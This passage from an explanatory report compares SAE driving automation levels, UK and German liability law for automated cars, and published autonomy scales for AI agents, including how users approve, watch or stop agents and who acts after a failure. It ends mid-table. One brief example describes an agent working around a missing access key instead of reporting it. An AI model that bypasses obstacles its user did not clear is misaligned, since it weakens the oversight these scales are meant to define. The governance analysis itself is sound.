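- **Outcome.** Both counts should cover the same events, such as crashes that injured someone. Counting every scrape for one feature and only airbag deployments for the other would be useless.

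Such a comparison would also take a great deal of driving. Even after 100 million miles on each side, a difference between 20 and 30 crashes could easily be luck. At an average of 20 miles per hour in traffic jams, 50,000 cars that each spent about two hours a week in jams would take a year to cover that distance. That is probably far more cars than have ever had a Level 3 feature, so the withdrawn systems cannot have been driven enough to settle the matter. The published figures for Level 2 systems and shuttles don't come close to matching on all three points either.

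Even a perfect comparison would rank the two features, not their levels. If the maker of the Level 2 feature later improved its software, the ranking might reverse even though both features kept their levels.

### Ordered by share of the task

SAE International is right that the levels do not rank safety or merit, but calling them "nominal", or mere labels, goes too far. Shuffling the numbers would lose information, because at each level the manufacturer gives the system all the work from the level before and then adds to it or, at Level 5, removes the limits on where and when the system works.

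The levels are ordered by how much of the driving task the system handles while it is on. A higher level may still be less safe, and developers don't have to build the lower levels first. The steps between levels also differ in kind, since one adds steering and another removes a limit on where the car can go, so an average or a fraction of levels is meaningless.

A higher level doesn't necessarily mean an easier job for the person. A driver at Level 2 has less to do than one at Level 0, but the experiments on supervision suggest that she may find it harder to do well. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean that a feature does more driving over a month. BMW's Level 2 assistant could easily drive more miles than its Level 3 feature, which worked only in traffic jams.

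How useful a level is depends on who is using it. SAE International points out that for someone who cannot drive, only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for a driver. A blind person traveling alone could not use Levels 1 to 3, because she could not act as the driver or the fallback-ready user. A Level 4 taxi would help her only where it operates. A driver whose commute seldom has traffic jams might reasonably prefer BMW's Level 2 feature to its Level 3 one, even if both cost the same.

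## Legal duties attached to each role

SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal". A Level 3 label means that a user may stop watching the road, but only a law can protect her from prosecution if the car speeds. A statute's wording is good evidence of what each person must do and when, but weaker evidence of who would win in court, because judges have had few Level 3 or Level 4 crashes to rule on.

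### Drivers, companies and supervisors

SAE International names three primary actors in driving: the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. A court can punish only the first of these. Lawmakers who want to relieve the user of responsibility for the driving therefore have to find another person or a company to answer for it. The UK and Germany have done this differently:

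| Legal role | Closest role in J3016 | Main duty | Answers for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User-in-charge (UK) | Fallback-ready user | Take control before a timed demand runs out | Her own conduct, and the driving once the time is up |
| Authorised self-driving entity (UK) | None | Meet the conditions of the vehicle's authorization | The way the vehicle drives |
| No-user-in-charge operator (UK) | Partly dispatcher, partly remote assistant | Oversee journeys that have no user-in-charge | Its oversight of those journeys |
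| Driver using an automated function (Germany) | Fallback-ready user | Stay ready to perceive, and take over without delay | A crash, unless she shows that she took due care |
| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Remote assistant | Assess maneuvers, and switch the function off when the vehicle signals the need | Damage caused by neglecting these duties |
| Keeper, usually the owner (Germany) | None | Maintain the vehicle and make sure that someone supervises it | Damage from operating the vehicle, regardless of fault |

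German and UK law both use the word "driver" for someone who is not driving in SAE International's sense. In J3016, a fallback-ready user becomes a driver only when she takes over. German law counts her as the driver even before that because she switched the function on, and UK law treats her as the driver but exempts her from some of the consequences. *Driving Automation Definitions* warns that driving may have a broader meaning in law. The broader meaning is probably convenient for lawmakers because many older rules, such as those on licenses and alcohol, apply to drivers.

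### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sorts features by whether they need a user-in-charge, not by SAE level. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, defines a user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorized feature is on.

While she has this role, she commits no offence through the way the car drives. If it runs a red light or fails to signal, she is not guilty. But the immunity covers only the driving, and she can still commit an offence in several other ways:

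- She is drunk or has no license, because the immunity does not extend to a driver's condition or qualifications.
- The car uses a toll road and nobody pays.
- The car stops somewhere illegal and she chooses to get out and leave it there.
- She turns the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.
- She has tampered with the car so that the feature works outside its authorized locations and circumstances, and the car then breaks a traffic law. In this case she loses the immunity for the driving too.

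The user-in-charge also loses her immunity if she ignores a transition demand for too long. PACTS (2024), the UK's Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, describes a transition demand as a timed demand from the vehicle for her to take control. It resembles the request to intervene at Level 3 but has a legal deadline.

A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat keeps her duties. The Act continues to treat her as the driver until someone else takes her place or the feature is off. The provision that does this does not mention the immunity, so she seems to lose it. If she is alone in the car, she may also be committing a new offence, using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone while she is using it in this way. Under J3016, a user also keeps her role when she stops performing it, but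 J3016 has no penalties.

The UK role does not match Level 3 exactly. Suppose a car has a Level 4 feature that works only on freeways. Under J3016, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. In the UK she could be a user-in-charge, because PACTS applies that term to the human driver of any vehicle that can drive itself for only part of the journey. If the feature's authorization included transition demands, she would have to stay awake for them, even if the car could always reach a minimal risk condition without her.

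### Who answers for the driving in the UK

The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for how the vehicle drives. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have such an entity, and that a public register will identify that entity. If the vehicle can travel empty or with only passengers, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must also oversee it. A robotaxi could therefore have one company responsible for its driving and another for overseeing its journeys.

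Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* describes the self-driving entity as primarily responsible for offences that result from the vehicle's driving. Part 2 of the Act removes the user's liability but does not make the company guilty of offences such as careless driving. The company's responsibility comes from Part 1, which regulates vehicles and the companies behind them. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for injuries and makes the insurer pay first if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself.

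Much of this does not apply yet, and a British driver cannot rely on the immunity until the relevant sections take effect. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (official copy, August 2024) states that the section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law on May 20, 2024. The legislation.gov.uk version also marks some provisions as prospective, meaning that they have never come into force or that their changes have no start date yet. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

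### Germany's duty to stay ready

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz), has had rules for Level 3 since 2017 and for Level 4 since 2021. A driver using an automated function may turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car, but she must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. She must take over without delay when the system asks her to, or when she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold.

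This is close to J3016's receptivity, and the second situation largely overlaps with its evident failures. If a tire bursts and the car issues no transition demand, a German driver probably has to take over anyway, as a fallback-ready user would. Under Part 2 of the UK Act, however, a burst tire does not end the immunity. The British user may still want to take over, but she is less likely to be prosecuted if she does not.

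Until this year, German law called these functions "highly or fully automated", which could mislead readers who knew the SAE levels. In J3016, "high" and "full" are the names of Levels 4 and 5, but the German phrase covered only Level 3, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. In January, the government proposed using "automated" instead because the old terms no longer matched international standards (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, 2026), and the current Act uses the new word.

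Level 4, which German law calls autonomous driving, has no driver. The Act requires a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, not a company. She does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. Suppose a driverless shuttle is stuck behind a parked van and can pass only by crossing a solid line. Because crossing it would break traffic law, the shuttle must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a maneuver and send her the data she needs to judge it. She must approve the maneuver if the data let her assess the situation and the maneuver would not endanger traffic. The shuttle then drives around the van by itself.

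Her role is therefore roughly what J3016 calls remote assistance, but with legal duties. She must switch the function off when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers at once if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. If she orders a maneuver that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop safely. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under a 2025 ordinance.

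The vehicle's keeper must maintain its systems and make sure that someone carries out the technical supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, secure the vehicle against attack and offer training to the people who operate it. J3016 is of little help with these duties because it describes what happens while a feature is on, and most of this work is done in a garage or an office.

### The UN rule on transition demands

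Neither law leaves the handover entirely to the user. Many countries, including Germany, apply UN Regulation 157, which sets technical requirements for automated lane keeping systems, a Level 3 feature for highways. The system must keep driving after it issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, it must begin a maneuver to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. The system must also check that the driver is in her seat and available, so it should detect a sleeping driver before she has to take over.

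The UN regulation requires roughly the confirmed handover that Inagaki and Sheridan wanted, while J3016 only permits it. The user has the same role under both, but her failure to take over is less dangerous under the UN regulation. The regulation governs how the system behaves and leaves fault to national law.

### One failed handover under two laws

Suppose a woman is using a Level 3 feature on a highway at 60 miles per hour. She is watching a film on the car's screen and wearing headphones. Spray from a truck covers a sensor, and the car issues a transition demand that gives her ten seconds, or 880 feet. The car then hits a van. The result depends on when it does so, and the UK column assumes that the Act is fully in force:

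| What happens | UK | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car hits the van after 4 seconds, while the feature is still driving | She has immunity for the driving | She is liable unless she shows that she took due care, including by staying ready |
| She takes over after 7 seconds, but the car has already drifted toward the van and hits it a second later | She has immunity unless her own driving in that last second was below the standard of a careful and competent driver | She has to show that she took over without delay and then drove carefully |
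| Nobody takes over, and the car hits the van after 14 seconds | Her immunity has ended, with one exception | She is clearly late and will struggle to show that she took due care |

The UK rules in the table concern criminal offences, while the German ones concern compensation. Under the German rules, the injured van driver does not have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the car's keeper is liable in all three cases, regardless of fault, and that the van driver can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. A technical defect in the automation is not normally an excuse. The car's driver is also presumed to be at fault, and therefore liable, unless she proves otherwise.

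The UK's one exception protects a user who is late to take over, provided the crash results from the car breaking a certain kind of authorization requirement, presumably one about how safely the car must behave when nobody takes over. The user could rely on the exception if the car should have slowed down and stopped but instead hit the van at full speed. She would need some evidence for it, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

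Losing the immunity does not automatically make her guilty. From that point the UK Act treats her as a driver who acted as she did, without attributing every movement of the car to her. A prosecutor could not claim that she steered into the van, but could argue that watching a film while her car headed toward it was careless or dangerous driving, and that case would be fairly easy to make.

The UK deadline is easier to apply than the German standard. A user given ten seconds to take over knows when her immunity ends. In Germany, lawyers read "without delay" as "without culpable delay", which allows some time to respond, and a court would have to decide how much time that gave someone wearing headphones in heavy spray. The German standard deals better, however, with a user who hears the alert and could easily take over in three seconds but finishes watching a scene first. In the UK, she would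 be immune for the whole ten seconds.

A deadline is fair only if people can meet it, and the takeover experiments don't establish how long nearly everyone needs. If a regulator allowed ten seconds and many attentive people needed twelve, the law would punish them for the regulator's mistake.

Both laws depend on accurate records. In the UK, a user who claims the immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to take over had not run out, which she can hardly do from memory. German law requires Level 3 cars to record their position, when the automated driving function was on, and when it prompted the driver to take over. These records come from the car, whose behavior may itself be in dispute.

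### American law and the verdict against Tesla

A 2019 Florida law treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is on, whether or not anyone is inside. This closely follows J3016's division between Levels 2 and 3, but it leaves open who pays, because software cannot pay. In California, police who stopped an empty robotaxi had no driver to ticket. Starting in July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 lets them send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

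Neither law would help someone using a Level 2 feature, because she is still the driver. But a crash in Florida shows that the manufacturer may share the blame. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

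Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026) divides the $243 million that Tesla has to pay into $43 million for its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

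Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or amend the judgment. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and according to The Daily Record she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief on Tesla's side. A coalition including the US Chamber of Commerce also filed one, arguing that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the apportionment may be overturned.

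The verdict is compatible with J3016, under which McGee would be the driver throughout. The jury gave him two thirds of the blame, as one might expect if watching the road was his job. But assigning that job to the driver does not excuse a manufacturer that makes it needlessly hard, and a jury can consider that too in a product-liability case. The NTSB likewise found fault with both the operator and the company after the Uber crash in Tempe. The jury's percentages are not a rule for other crashes, and another jury could hear much the same evidence and blame the driver for everything.

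### Permission to change a role

The UK and Germany do not let a manufacturer relieve the driver of her duties simply by assigning a feature a higher level.

In the UK, the Secretary of State can authorize a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test. In outline, its maker must intend a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The first requirement resembles SAE International's design intent, and the second is about capability. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorization must specify whether each feature needs a user-in-charge, how to switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test. Like J3016, the Act therefore attaches the role to a feature and its conditions of use.

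German law sets technical requirements for each kind of function. A Level 3 car must be able to obey traffic law, let the driver override it at any time, detect when the driver needs to take over, and alert the driver early enough. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these requirements, and the function needs approval under European or international rules. The operator of a Level 4 vehicle needs approval for both the vehicle and the area where it will drive. EU-wide approval for such vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500 a year.

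Under these rules, the invented company that sold identical software with two manuals could not move its customers in Germany from Level 2 to Level 3 by printing a new manual or sending out a software update. If a car already contains an automated function that the applicable international rules do not describe, the manufacturer needs special permission from the Federal Motor Transport Authority before anyone may activate it on public roads. A software improvement alone therefore cannot end the driver's duties.

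German law also covers test vehicles, which are an awkward case for J3016. The Act requires a separate test permit and someone to watch the vehicle constantly: a driver for an automated function, or a physically present technical supervisor for an autonomous one. The duty of the person on board therefore depends on both the feature's intended level and the fact that the company is still testing it.

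The hypothetical company could avoid the UK's self-driving test, as it could China's safety standard, by selling only the supervised version. Its customers would then have no immunity, even if the car could have passed the test. A court could examine the company's choices, as the jury did with Tesla's, but only after a crash that might have killed someone.

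## What existing agent autonomy scales measure

British and German law separate the question of whether a vehicle can drive itself from the question of what the person inside must do. Published scales for AI agents often cover only one of these questions or combine the two, so the same number can describe quite different arrangements. Level 4 on one scale means that the user approves consequential actions. On another, it means that the user sets a goal and approves no individual steps. On a third, the user supervises the work and approves the output.

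Four questions help to compare the scales:

- Does a level depend on the user's role, on what the agent may do, or on what it can do?
- Who must act when the agent fails or cannot continue?
- Does the level apply to an agent mode or to a whole product?
- Do the levels describe agents, or prescribe how people should deploy them?

Comparing definitions can show where they are unclear or contradict each other, but finding out whether using a scale prevents accidents would take records of what agents did while it was in use.

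### One agent with five user roles

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers intend an agent to operate without its user. In every version of their example about generative AI and the American economy, the agent can operate a graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents, all on a computer that it shares with the user. Only her part changes:

| Level | User's role | How the research goes | How she can step in |
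| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | She plans the work and opens the sources. The agent offers search terms, summaries and code | She controls everything already |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan. She edits it, gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and checks its references with her | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
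| 4 | Approver | The agent shows her its plan without seeking comments, and contacts her only for a password, an approval or help with an obstacle | Refuse an approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and delivers a finished report | Read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 can be small. Before writing a report, a Level 3 agent might ask the user what kind of document they want, while a Level 4 agent chooses casual bullet points and asks the user to confirm. The same model could do either, so the level depends on the developer's choice and not on the model's ability. Of the scales compared here, this one is closest to J3016.

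Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with more tools has more agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through calculations all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The driverless shuttle is like the calculator agent, and a supervised car that can cross a city is like the agent with many tools.

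Unlike in J3016, the user may be another AI agent. For instance, a chatbot that consults a medical agent is the medical agent's user. If a chatbot can also be the approver, Level 4 doesn't guarantee that a person sees anything before the agent acts.

The roles are also a poor measure of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* nevertheless rates risk by role, with Levels 1 and 2 as low, Levels 3 and 4 as medium, and Level 5 as high, regardless of the agent's other properties. It would rate a calculator agent at Level 5 as high risk even if the agent's mistakes could not hurt anyone. This may be a sensible precaution for a company with hundreds of agents to review, but Feng and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They conclude that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs a simple approval first pose similar risks if a user can supply the approval.

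### Design choice or test result

The levels describe the user's role. Because outsiders might not accept a developer's word for an agent's level, Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would prescribe the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an independent body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, with a documented argument that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would test this claim privately and issue a certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if new tools or a new environment invalidated it.

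The proposed test is harder to reconcile with the idea that a level is a design decision. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is Level 5. If not, a user gives it a little more help in each round, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

Suppose an agent completes 85 percent of the tasks alone and 93 percent when a user approves or rejects its choices. The agent is Level 5 if the passing mark is 80 percent, but Level 4 if the mark is 90 percent. The agent and the customer's job are the same in both cases. If the developer built the agent to run without user involvement, Level 4 also describes a user role that the product doesn't offer.

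The test does work for an agent that really waits for permission. The agent would stop in the first round because nobody is there to approve anything, and the evaluators would correctly conclude that it isn't Level 5. The test therefore seems better suited to checking whether an agent asks for the involvement its developer claims than to assigning a level from the agent's score. SAE International similarly treats levels as assigned rather than measured, but accepts that a manufacturer's label can be wrong.

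It is also unclear whether a level applies to a whole product or to one of its modes. The fixed example implies that one product could offer all five roles. But Feng and colleagues classify OpenAI's Operator as a Level 2 agent, and they base the example systems in their web edition on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. If a developer has since added a mode in which the user only approves, a single level no longer describes the product.

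### Permission and capability at an oil company

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two scales to describe an agent's autonomy. They work at ExxonMobil, where reviewers have to decide how much freedom each of the company's agents may have. The "allowed autonomy" scale, from A1 to A5, covers what an agent has permission to do, and the "autonomous capability" scale, from C1 to C5, covers what it is able to do.

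| | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for one limited task at a time | Recognizes patterns and returns a result when called |
| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises, and people carry out any action | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision | Uses tools to complete tasks that people define |
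| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes decisions within them | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts |

An agent's capability level limits its permission level, so an agent at C3 may have a permission level of A3 at most. Reviewers assess capability first and then choose a permission level within that limit, considering how much damage the agent could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the application.

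One of the two deployed examples repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. An employee can ask the system to "find and fix data gaps". A supervising agent then passes the work to specialized agents, which locate the gap, look through logs for the cause and start a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialized agent is C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents plan and carry out several steps toward a goal.

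ExxonMobil nevertheless runs the system at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems use, or make the data worse without anyone noticing. A human supervisor therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions, and can step in or reverse them. The company could also run the system at A2, where it would recommend repairs and people would make them, and its capability would still be C4.

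The other example is an assistant for engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 but allow it only to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

These cases show that a company can apply both scales to real systems. Zheng and colleagues say the cases also show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no errors that supervisors caught and no comparison with systems that had more freedom. They also assessed their own company's agents. They leave for future work how judgments about levels vary between applications, so it isn't known whether two teams would give the same agent the same rating.

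Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but the ceiling in their table doesn't allow it. A simple program that sorts incoming invoices into two folders might be C1, which limits it to A1, where a person has to call it every time, even though it could probably run unattended for years. The driverless shuttle in Toulouse also has modest ability and nobody on board to watch it. J3016 can accommodate the shuttle because a Level 4 feature needs enough ability only for its own operational design domain. The ExxonMobil ceiling depends on the agent's general sophistication rather than on whether it is good enough for a particular job.

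### Do SAE-style scales merge capability and permission?

Zheng and colleagues argue that scales modeled on SAE's levels or on human job roles often "implicitly combine technical capability and permitted autonomy into a single progression". They want to keep the two separate because a company may have good reasons to restrict a very capable agent.

This criticism is mostly wrong about J3016 itself. A manufacturer can sell very capable software as a Level 2 feature, just as ExxonMobil runs a C4 system at A3, and J3016's minimum capabilities work much like the ExxonMobil ceiling. The criticism does apply to the step from Level 4 to Level 5, and perhaps to Level 2, because of the note about limited detection and response.

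A single number also leaves out how much ability a developer is holding back. A reviewer who reads "C4, deployed at A3" learns that the agent might one day be able to work with less supervision, while "C3, deployed at A3" means that it has reached its limit. "Level 2" does not distinguish between these cases. The difference matters to an engineer or regulator considering changing the level, but much less to a driver, who has to watch the road either way.

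But J3016 grades roles, not permission, and agents with the same permission level can leave people with different roles. At A3, for example, a human must approve an agent's actions unless they are reversible or have other safeguards. An employee who approves each repair job can answer her email until a request arrives, but one who relies on reversing bad jobs has to look for the damage herself. The first is waiting for a signal, as in a Level 3 car, and the second is supervising, as in a Level 2 car.

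Some scales that resemble SAE's fit the criticism better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades research done with AI from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much people intervene. Like SAE International, it warns that the levels do not measure intelligence or merit by themselves. But a Level 2 system needs substantial human selection or approval, whereas a Level 5 system can identify important problems and invent new methods. If a laboratory required a scientist to approve every experiment by a system that could do this, the system would have the ability of Level 5 and the human involvement of Level 2.

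*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) combines two other measures in one scale. As the levels rise, the user provides less input and the developers write less of the code that determines what the agent does. These do not always change together. A payroll program might run every month without any input even though its developers wrote every line, while an agent that writes its own code might ask the user before running each piece. The paper's main concern is that people give up control as agents gain it, so it makes some sense to count both kinds of control.

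### Scales for general ability and for work done

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in 2023 to track progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a wide range of tasks. One of its two scales compares a system's performance with that of skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The other scale covers how people use the system, rising from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. Better performance makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues accept that people may prefer a lower one. *Levels of AGI* therefore separated capability from autonomy before the ExxonMobil framework did, although it was not designed to authorize particular deployments.

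The job titles on these scales are easy to mix up. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the AI, which helps when a person calls on it, but in Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent does most of the work. A manager told only that an agent works "at consultant level" could confuse the agent's role with her own.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of several properties of an agent, alongside generality and the complexity of the goals it can handle. Generality ranges from agents built for one task to agents that can move between fields. They describe goal complexity as a critical part of an agent's overall capability because it affects whether the agent could replace human labor. Although they adapted their autonomy levels from SAE's, the result describes the agent rather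 than its user's job. That suits a government deciding which agents need attention, but it's less useful to someone who has just started using one.

Another scale measures how much of a job AI actually does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, assesses how close AI is to doing AI research. It divides this research into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 to 5. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

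In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied this scale to its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as part of an effort to show the public how far AI is building its own successors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding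 a problem, then developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

These percentages describe practice, which depends on capability, permission and habit. The share at level 4 could have risen because Claude improved, because managers allowed it to do more, or because researchers stopped directing it so closely. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down, which would change what people let Claude do rather than what it can do. Measuring practice is reasonable for tracking how fast AI research is changing, but it reverses the rule in J3016 that people's behavior does not alter their role. If a researcher who is supposed to supervise Claude approves everything without reading it, the task might move toward level 5 even though her job hasn't changed.

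### The scales side by side

The table applies the four questions to the main scales, with J3016 for comparison.

| Scale | What decides the level | Who must act after a failure | What gets a level | Describes or prescribes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J3016 | The division of the driving task, by design | The driver at Levels 0 to 2, the fallback-ready user at 3, the system at 4 and 5 | A feature | Describes |
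| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The user, for obstacles that the agent reports at Levels 1 to 4. Otherwise unclear | A design, though the examples include whole products | Describes, but certificates would set a maximum |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1 to A5 | Permission | The supervisor at A3. People are available at A4, and A5 names nobody | One deployment of a system | Prescribes |
| Zheng and colleagues, C1 to C5 | Capability | Not covered | A whole system | Describes |
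| Morris and colleagues, autonomy levels | How a person and an AI work together | Not covered | A way of using AI | Describes |
| Epoch AI, as used by Anthropic | How much of the work AI does in practice | A person corrects the AI's course at 4. Otherwise unclear | A task | Describes |

### Who acts after a failure

The third column has the most gaps. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records to a new database, and something goes wrong after 25,000. The information the shop needs depends on the kind of failure.

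The roles in Feng and colleagues work well when the agent detects that it is stuck, for example because it needs a password. At Levels 2 to 4 the agent tells the user, and at Level 5 it keeps trying or finds a way around the obstacle. In an example they give, the user has no access key for an analysis tool that a Level 4 agent needs, so the agent changes the analysis to do without the tool.

A mistake the agent doesn't detect is harder to handle. For example, it may have been copying each customer's old address instead of the current one. A Level 4 user only has to respond when the agent contacts her, and it has no reason to contact her about this. If she is supposed to check the records anyway, she is supervising, and "approver" is a misleading name for her job. If she isn't, the agent has to be responsible for finding the mistake, and it should be good enough to do so. J3016 settles this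 for cars by making the driver responsible at Level 2 and the system at Level 3.

The agent might also crash without sending a message. In the shop's case, the sign of failure might be a progress bar that has not moved for an hour. J3016 requires a Level 3 user to respond to a comparable sign in a car, such as a burst tire, but none of the agent scales in the table gives the user a similar duty.

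Pressing the off-switch on a Level 5 agent stops it from doing more damage, but leaves the shop's customers split between two databases while new orders keep arriving. Somebody then has to make the shop safe. The counterpart of a minimal risk condition might be to pause orders and go back to the old database. Feng and colleagues don't require either the user or the agent to be able to do this. The omission is understandable because their example is a research report, and an agent that fails halfway through one leaves only an unfinished document.

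Zheng and colleagues come closer to naming who is responsible. At A3, the agent's actions are under supervision and people can interrupt them. At A4, people "remain available for exception handling and escalation", which sounds like a fallback-ready user. But the level does not specify how quickly they must respond, or what the agent should do with the half-moved records in the meantime. At A5, the organization is accountable for failures, so the shop's customers know whom to blame, but the level does not specify which employee has to restore the database.

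*Defining AI Agents* describes research by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which participants were uncertain about their role when they used agents, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. A clearer scale would not be enough to fix that, since some drivers in the Volvo experiments hit the object despite clear instructions. But users can hardly learn when to take over if the developer has not decided when they should.

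The user roles also create a gap that J3016 avoids. A collaborator at Level 2 can take over the half-finished database move from the agent and complete it herself. At Level 3, she may only be able to pause the agent and send it instructions. Under J3016, a manufacturer may relieve the user of the fallback only if the system can perform it. An agent can move from Level 2 to Level 3 on this scale without getting any better at rescuing the database, even though its user may lose the means to do so.

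## How people supervise agents in practice

A developer can decide what an agent's user should do, but the user may do less, or something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 73 percent of the actions its customers' agents took had a human "in the loop" in some way. The estimate is probably too high, because the Claude model that sorted the actions sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. It is also hard to interpret, because a person can be involved in at least four ways:

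| Behavior | What the user does | Closest counterpart in driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving beforehand | Allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it | Confirming a lane change that the car proposes |
| Watching | Follows the work and interrupts if something looks wrong | Supervising an SAE Level 2 feature |
| Answering a request | Does something else until the agent asks for help | Standing ready at SAE Level 3 |
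| Reviewing afterwards | Checks the finished work, then accepts, corrects or undoes it | None, because nobody can undo a crash |

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns coding agents. Approving and reviewing leave records that researchers can count, but watching mostly doesn't, because a user who watches carefully and sees nothing wrong leaves the same log as one who isn't watching.

### Thirty agents and the levels they span

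Product documents show which of these behaviors a developer has provided for. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025. They started from 95 candidates and kept those that met three sets of conditions:

- **Agency.** The agent could pursue a broad goal with little oversight, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer, and cope with loosely worded instructions.
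- **Importance.** The agent attracted many searches or a large following on the code-sharing site GitHub, or its developer was worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several AI safety or transparency initiatives.
- **Practicality.** Anyone could use it for general tasks without being a software engineer.

This left 12 chat products (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet), and 13 enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for routine business work. Staufer and colleagues rated them on the scale of five user roles, from operator to observer, that Feng had developed with McDonald and Zhang.

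| Kind of product | Typical levels |
| --- | --- |
| Chat assistants that take turns with the user | 1 to 3 |
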